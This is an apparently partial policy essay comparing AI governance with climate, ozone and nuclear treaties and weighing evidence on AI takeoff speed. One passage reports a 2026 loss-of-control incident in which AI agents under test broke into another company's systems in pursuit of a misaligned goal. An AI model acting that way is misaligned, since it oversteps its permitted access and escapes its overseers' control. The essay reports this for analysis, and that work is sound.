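The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries, which were to cut emissions by an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was about to miss its target. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Meanwhile, the world's fossil emissions rose to about one and a half times their 1990 level.

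The Paris Agreement dropped imposed targets. Each country sets its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, with no penalty for failure. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice. Around 2015, forecasts of warming by the end of the century were about 3°C to 3.5°C. The forecast is now 2.8°C under existing policies, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and about 2.6°C if countries keep their promises. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before.

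UNEP gives the agreement much of the credit, but it is hard to say how much it deserves, because solar power became cheap over the same years, partly thanks to German and Chinese subsidies that began before Paris. Either way, the remaining gap is large. The best-case path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, and current promises would achieve 11% to 15%.

The process is also easy to block, since the annual conference makes its main decisions by consensus. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, the 2026 meeting in Antalya settled 36 agenda items but ended without an overall agreement because countries could not agree on what to say about fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, though they write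 for a campaign network that sides with developing countries. They also report that the meeting postponed several items to the following year, including how the conference should make decisions.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked better

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases addressed an easier problem. A few chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont opposed regulation for years but changed sides in 1986. It expected American rules anyway, preferred that its foreign competitors face the same ones, and was well placed to sell the replacements.

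When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, chemists knew of promising substitutes for CFCs, but companies were not yet making them in quantity. The common claim that substitutes were already available is therefore only partly true. The treaty created the market that made them worth producing. Some of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to phase those down as well.

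The treaty's design also helped. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990, a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas had been rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

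| | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who has to change** | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few developers now, perhaps many later |
| **Substitutes** | Ready within years | Good for electricity and cars, poor for flying | None for general-purpose models |
| **Agreed measure** | Gases in the air | Emissions and temperature | None |
| **Partial restraint** | Helps | Helps | Depends on rivals |

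AI resembles the ozone problem in its number of producers, but it is harder to replace than either CFCs or fossil fuels. DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell refrigerants, but a company that gave up general-purpose AI would have little to offer in its place. The nearest substitute is software built for a single task. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that such tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. They could replace some uses of riskier general systems, but few if any of the uses that make those systems so valuable.

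The resemblance to ozone may also be temporary. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies also need to adapt. If AI techniques keep spreading as they have, governments could try a treaty among a few producers only in the near future. The spread of AI through ordinary firms already looks more like the climate problem, with many users and no single place to intervene.

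### AI bodies modelled on the IPCC

For AI, governments have so far copied the scientific side of climate policy but not its treaties. The IPCC, founded in 1988, reviews published research rather than doing its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later.

The first imitation was the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the request of the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. The first edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, in February 2026, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report covers general-purpose AI and makes no specific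 policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel covers AI's benefits and risks but not military matters, and it may inform policy but not prescribe it. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the full report is due in 2027. By late November it had also published two shorter briefs, one on a loss-of-control incident and one on what countries need in order to benefit from AI.

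Governments do not approve the panel's text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, while developing countries wanted a loose one. Independence from industry was less controversial, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticizes the content, arguing that the panel's consensus definition of AI leaves out the people who design the systems.

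The same UN resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, and the next is in New York in May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the chairs' summary covers unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. The meeting set no limits on anyone, and in that respect the Dialogue is about where the climate talks were in 1992, or a little before.

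### Can a consensus report keep up?

An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than a thousandfold in six years, so an IPCC-style report on AI capabilities would be badly out of date by the time it appeared. An annual report would be less dated but still fall behind. Nine months after the first International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the field was moving too fast for one report a year and began publishing updates in between.

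The UN panel's brief on the loss-of-control incident shows that a scientific body can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released its assessment on 21 September. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel found a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together outside a laboratory. In exchange for this speed, briefs get less scientific checking than full reports, and the panel issued this one unedited.

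A slower report is still useful for questions whose answers stay valid for more than a year, such as whether companies' safety procedures work or which harms have occurred. But it can't resolve what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which governments that wait for proof may get it too late to act on it.

Ozone negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the research flights that produced the decisive evidence against CFCs were still under way over Antarctica. The first version only required rich countries to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. But it provided for regular scientific reviews and allowed members to tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without ratifying a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996. The reviews appeared only every few years, but that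 was fast enough because governments could respond to each one by adjusting an existing rule. The AI panels publish far more often, but governments have no international limit on AI to tighten in response.

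## What the nuclear analogy shows and where it fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they address four fairly separate problems: how people first try to control a powerful new technology, how rival states can avoid war over it, what treaties and international bodies can do, and how to regulate safety at home. Many of the works on domestic safety, which have little to do with bombs, examine nuclear power stations, where an operator must show a regulator that certain risks stay below a set level. These works are fairly optimistic that governments could require the same of AI developers.

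Many of the writers use the analogy in ways that don't need a close match. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help describe a rivalry precisely even where its details are new, and they look for warnings. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, despite its military security. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because close rivals would leave them little time for it.

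Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. American officials once seriously considered handing the bomb over to an international body, so a similar idea for AI isn't absurd. The precedent doesn't show that such a plan would work, and the American one failed. But this is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore pay more attention to how people reasoned and bargained than to the result.

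### A sudden invention, then a yearly danger

Ord also contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes. The bomb came from an unpredictable breakthrough and poses a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while climate change is a gradual process that is certain to do some damage. Ord is describing the bomb's invention and a possible nuclear war, whereas Kasirzadeh's own comparison with greenhouse gases concerns the stockpiling that followed the invention. The nuclear case therefore includes both sudden change and gradual accumulation, the two patterns that people debate in AI.

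The invention was sudden and nobody can undo it. What followed was a hazard, a danger that could strike in any year and usually doesn't. If the chance of nuclear war is *h* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A 1% annual risk of disaster adds up to about 63% over a century. Any constant risk, however small, makes disaster nearly certain in the end, but a falling risk may not. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total over all future time is about 18%. People can therefore live with an invention they cannot undo if they keep making it less dangerous.

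Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war. Washington and Moscow have both had the bomb since 1949 without fighting one. If the risk was 1% a year, they had a 46% chance of getting through those 77 years, and if it was 0.1%, they had a 93% chance, so the record fits either. The historian Adam Tooze complains in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that analogies of this kind tend to comfort people, and one of his examples is the belief that the nuclear arms race "was managed". The arithmetic gives him some support, since a world that escaped a 54% risk of nuclear war would have the same record as one that managed the danger well.

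The arsenals themselves did build up incrementally, though quickly. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. The world total passed 60,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. Unlike carbon dioxide, this stock went down when governments decided to reduce it. Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases fits the number of weapons better than the danger they pose. That danger probably didn't fall in proportion to the stock, because a few hundred warheads are enough to ruin a large country, and the risk of war depends heavily on crises and misunderstandings.

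The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* proposes nuclear winter as a better model for AI than nuclear war itself. Many of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come after the strikes, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and harvests could fail in countries that no bomb had hit. The essay warns that picturing AI as a sudden strike encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. It focuses instead on disruption that spreads from one system to another, such as the distrust that AI-made disinformation creates.

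That is a good description of how harm from AI could spread, and it is close to Kasirzadeh's own view. It describes less well how the harm would begin. A nuclear winter would follow an unmistakable event, a war, whereas distrust can build up without one.

### How the early chance of control was lost

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, and urged them to open talks with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt's main impression was that Bohr might be a security risk.

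After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became official policy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, led a committee that produced a detailed plan in March 1946. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its main scientific influence. The plan assumed that inspections alone could not stop cheating, so a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's supply of uranium and similar materials and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Enforcement relied more on openness than on punishment, and so, as a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, the plan depended on Soviet and American cooperation.

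Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. His version promised swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and took away the Soviet veto on atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Andrei Gromyko's counter-proposal reversed the order, with countries first destroying all atomic bombs within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

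In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Three years later the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats that test as the end of any chance for agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe put the end earlier. In their account, the American government had given up hope by mid-1946, and both sides kept talking mainly for propaganda.

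Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure to reach an agreement had several causes, and that fewer would have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb straight after Hiroshima. American officials relied on their own bomb to defend Europe with a much smaller army, and they expected to stay ahead for years. One war plan assumed an American monopoly until 1956, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement.

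This history is an awkward precedent for people who want to govern AI before it becomes dangerous. The talks began within months of Hiroshima, when only a handful of bombs existed and the public was frightened, and they still failed. Starting early meant there was little to dismantle, but it also meant only one side had the weapon, so almost any order of steps left somebody exposed.

### Why agreement came later

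The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had imagined. It helped countries use nuclear power and checked that they weren't diverting material to weapons, but it owned no mines. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

By then the superpowers had a common interest in stopping the spread. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them. Serious negotiations began in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others promised not to acquire the weapons and accepted IAEA checks, and in return kept access to nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer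 than Kennedy feared. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan may have done as much as the treaty to keep the number low.

In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this success with the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in keeping nuclear weapons from anyone else.

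Even then they found it hard to agree on checking each other. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), their differences over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of yearly inspections on each other's territory. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would allow three. That summer they settled for a ban that exempted underground tests and that each could monitor largely from outside the other's territory.

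The NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima. At a hazard of 1% a year, a wait that long carries a 21% risk of nuclear war. That risk is terrible, but it leaves a good chance of reaching an agreement, which then lowers the risk in every later year. A similar delay would be tolerable for AI only if its risk were also spread over many years. If most of the risk falls in the few years around the arrival of superhuman systems, as the transition view holds, a treaty 23 years later would come too late to reduce most of it.

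AI rivals may also never reach a period of mutual vulnerability. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, and they see no obvious such plateau for AI. A leader that gains from every further advance always has a reason to refuse a deal. James Fearon's view that AI won't cancel nuclear deterrence suggests the opposite, because the United States and China would then be vulnerable to each other throughout an AI race. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that mutual vulnerability is enough. They think the major powers would first need a shared idea of what stability in AI looks like, which they don't yet have.

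The NPT also required less of the superpowers than many people want from an AI treaty. It mainly restricted other countries, and the world's nuclear arsenals grew by more than half over the next two decades. If the United States and China adopted a similar treaty for AI, they might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states while racing each other as fast as before.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

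Much of an IAEA inspector's work is accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and for each site the inspector checks that

opening stock + deliveries in − deliveries out − closing stock = 0

A shortfall may mean somebody has diverted material. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals help show whether anyone has opened a store, and dust from the walls can contain traces of uranium that the country never declared. But the accounts never balance exactly. A plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, and measures it to within 1%, could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs at the agency's figure of 8 kilograms each.

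Accounting also can't cover a site that nobody has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a complex they had regularly visited. Many countries have since given the agency wider access.

Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), otherwise sceptical of the analogy in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept this part of it because nobody can train a leading model without a large supply of chips. The supply chain is also narrow, since the factories that make the best chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In a 2023 study that Hatz covers, Baker argues that verification (checking, by means the parties accept, that others are keeping an agreement) could become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons. Governments would have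 to focus on physical inputs such as chips and develop the methods in advance.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Detection** | Gives off radiation | Gives off only ordinary heat |
| **Amount needed** | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
| **Useful life** | Very long for plutonium | A few years at the leading edge |
| **Making another copy** | Takes as much material again | Takes only a copy of the file |

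Of these differences, the fall in the number of chips needed is perhaps the hardest for an inspector to handle. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough. Inspectors could safely lose track of 20,000 chips at the start, but by the end 2,000 missing chips would be more than enough to train the system. The short life of chips helps a little, because a hidden stock loses much of its value within a few years, while hidden plutonium doesn't.

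In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case for controlling AI through computing power. According to Hatz, they acknowledged two of these limits: chips are harder to detect than uranium, and the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Once a model is released, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. People still need chips to run the model, but usually far fewer than were needed to train it.

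Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. They overstate this a little, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either purpose, which is why governments have argued about Iran's for more than two decades. But a bomb-maker has to enrich the uranium further, whereas a model that helps chemists find new drugs may already be able to help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

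Hickey, another writer in Hatz's review, suggests making permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. The precedent is a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of missiles, so finding even one would prove a violation. Checking AI systems this way raises the problem of 1946 again, because an inspector who can see enough of a data centre to know what it is training may also see enough to copy the method or plan an attack. A verified pause of the kind proposed in 2026 would have to address this risk.

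### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they think rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. They adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to attack because the other could still strike back. Their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), replaces retaliation with sabotage.

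The reasoning begins with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival might control the system and dominate everyone, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it has a strong reason to stop the project. It also has the means, because a large AI project depends on data centres, power supplies and staff that outsiders can reach. The state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The rival foresees this and holds back. Since each side can threaten the other in the same way, neither tries to build superintelligence alone.

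Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in this position. They recommend making it more stable, for instance by agreeing beforehand which acts would bring which response and by building data centres far from cities.

Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues soon disputed the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Nuclear retaliation answers an act that nobody could miss, whereas sabotage has to come before the feared event and rests on a guess about a project's prospects. Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Say that *p* is the chance that the rival's project would end in domination or disaster, *L* the loss if it did, *q* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including any war that follows. Sabotage is worthwhile if

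*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

With *L* at 100, *q* at 0.5 and *C* at 5, a state should attack once *p* passes 10%. But nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, so a state may attack a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one. The developer doesn't know its rival's estimate, so it can't tell how far it may safely go. Outsiders may see little if the decisive progress comes from better methods inside an existing data centre, as it might with recursive self-improvement. The developer can also protect itself by burying its data centres or spreading them out. If that lowers *q* to 0.1, an attack isn't worthwhile until *p* passes 50%.

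Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union could get the bomb, and one listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for the same. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to aim them. A strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of much of Europe. Officials also felt little urgency because they thought the Soviet bomb was years away. Sabotage has been easier against weaker states, such as Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it went on to pursue a bomb in secret.

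MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning that governments may turn to sabotage than as a recipe for stability.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most people have no use for plutonium, so governments could restrict it without disturbing daily life. AI is a general-purpose technology, and a limit strict enough to stop its military uses could also stop many ordinary ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues for this reason that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for specific sectors. But a hospital needs good software, not necessarily the largest model, so the objection is stronger against controlling all AI than against controlling a few very large training runs.

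Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. In the 1940s, states controlled their nuclear programmes and could make promises about them directly. A government today has to bring its own AI companies under control before it can make such promises to another government. This supports the conclusion of *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

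AI models are easy to copy, which is a more serious problem for non-proliferation. Shipping reactors or centrifuges abroad is likely to attract attention, but a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few storage drives. Anyone who has them can remove many of the safeguards with some cheap extra training. Klyman and Piliero would therefore limit what states do with AI more than what they possess. They cite a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets through hacking. The naval agreement lasted, but within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge, probably because a secret theft is much harder to prove than a near-collision at sea.

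Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, matches different analogies to different kinds of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. This division is sensible, but a system may move from the first category to the second as training becomes cheaper.

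AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people in 1945 had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, while the accident risks of AI are subtle or sound far-fetched. This difference helps to explain why governments aren't discussing anything as radical as Oppenheimer's plan. It is less clear that a disaster would produce an agreement, since the proposals that Hiroshima made possible in 1946 still failed.

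### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. She wants to give the American government time and space to address the many potential threats from advanced AI. A crash programme makes that difficult because delaying for the sake of caution looks like helping the enemy.

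Gibbons does find one nuclear parallel useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. The model's harm would come later and through other people, such as criminals who use it to attack power grids. In both cases she sees a danger in giving one person so much responsibility, and a national project with a single director wouldn't remove that danger.

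A crash programme also needs a goal that people can recognise when they reach it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* objects, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI has no clear endpoint. People who expect recursive self-improvement would reply that it has one, even if nobody can say exactly where. If they are right, the Manhattan Project is a closer comparison, but hardly a more encouraging one. The Americans began the project largely because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found strong evidence that the German programme had never got far. Work at Los Alamos still continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

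## Evidence on how abrupt the change is

AI's capability, adoption and social effects could change at different speeds, some abruptly and others slowly. Capability is what the best systems can do in tests, adoption is how much people use them, and social effects are what then happens to output, jobs and power. The three positions imply different predictions about each.

| | Capability | Adoption | Social effect |
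| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Transition view** | Speeds up sharply once AI does the research | Can stay low outside a few companies and armies | Small until late, then very fast |
| **Correctable-accumulation view** | May be fast, but matters less than it seems | Slow, especially where errors are costly | Gradual, with harms visible while still local |
| **Accumulation-to-collapse view** | Steady progress is enough | Broad, because competition punishes firms that hold back | Gradual at first, then very hard to reverse |

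Rapid progress in the laboratory therefore can't decide the matter alone, and neither can a calm economy.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming influence. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. As the research group AI Impacts summarises his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels are hard to apply because nobody has defined exactly when a takeoff starts or ends. Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise.

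Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than current growth. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people in any job and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1.2% of human output, so total output roughly doubled over those four years too, and a little growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the takeoff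 would be fast, because the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before it.

Christiano's test measures only AI's effect on society. Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass while economic output was still growing normally, so a government that watched only output might notice it too late.

### When AI research speeds itself up

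The main argument for a sharp acceleration in capability is that AI systems will take over AI research. Software efficiency doubles when a new method lets developers train an equally good model with half the computing power. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done to date doubles.

Each doubling of efficiency then requires the research total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the previous doubling did. But if AI supplies the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the speed of the research. Each doubling therefore takes

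2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | About 1.7 years |

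An *r* of 1.2 produces acceleration, but over ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) it saves only about two years compared with a steady pace. Whether *r* is above 1 determines whether progress would speed up at all. For the change to be abrupt, *r* has to be well above 1 or the first doubling has to be very short.

Nobody knows *r* well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if it is 3.6, each takes 0.6 times as long.

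Historical figures may credit research with efficiency gains that depended largely on bigger training runs, because research and computing power grew together and some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If AI took over research while the number of chips stayed fixed, growing scale would no longer add to such gains. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

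In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it suggests that AI researchers would have to be good at producing training data as well as inventing algorithms.

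### Chips and experiments as a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a thousand AI researchers who share one set of chips may spend most of their time waiting. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed. Doubling the labour then raises the speed of research by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. It would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

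This is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute many experiments need. The simpler formula assumes the opposite extreme, that the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time software efficiency doubles. The truth is likely in between, since a method meant for the largest models may need testing at close to full size.

### How fast capability is growing

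METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), an essay for the Anthropic Institute, reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It also reports that Anthropic's models could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that.

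Those figures mean a 22-fold rise in the first year and an eightfold rise in the second. The smaller second rise may not be a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly sound. It changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

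*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It then checked how well each curve predicted later models' scores. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit used one straight line for older models and a second, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

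A single invention that raised the pace once would produce this pattern, whereas research that kept speeding itself up should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI couldn't rule out continuing acceleration, because several steepening curves fitted individual measures well. The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

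In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150, so the gain between the two models was about 19 points a year. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and the speed-up is modest even if there is one.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

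Pretraining loss shows a much more striking acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these numbers over a long text, and lower is better.

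In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published these losses for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from them that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

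OpenAI's research may not have sped up sevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, though he doubts that the break is an artefact. On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, released a model that put two years of research into practice at once. Averaged over the whole period since early 2024, the fall is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. That is still an acceleration, but a backlog would explain much of the jump.

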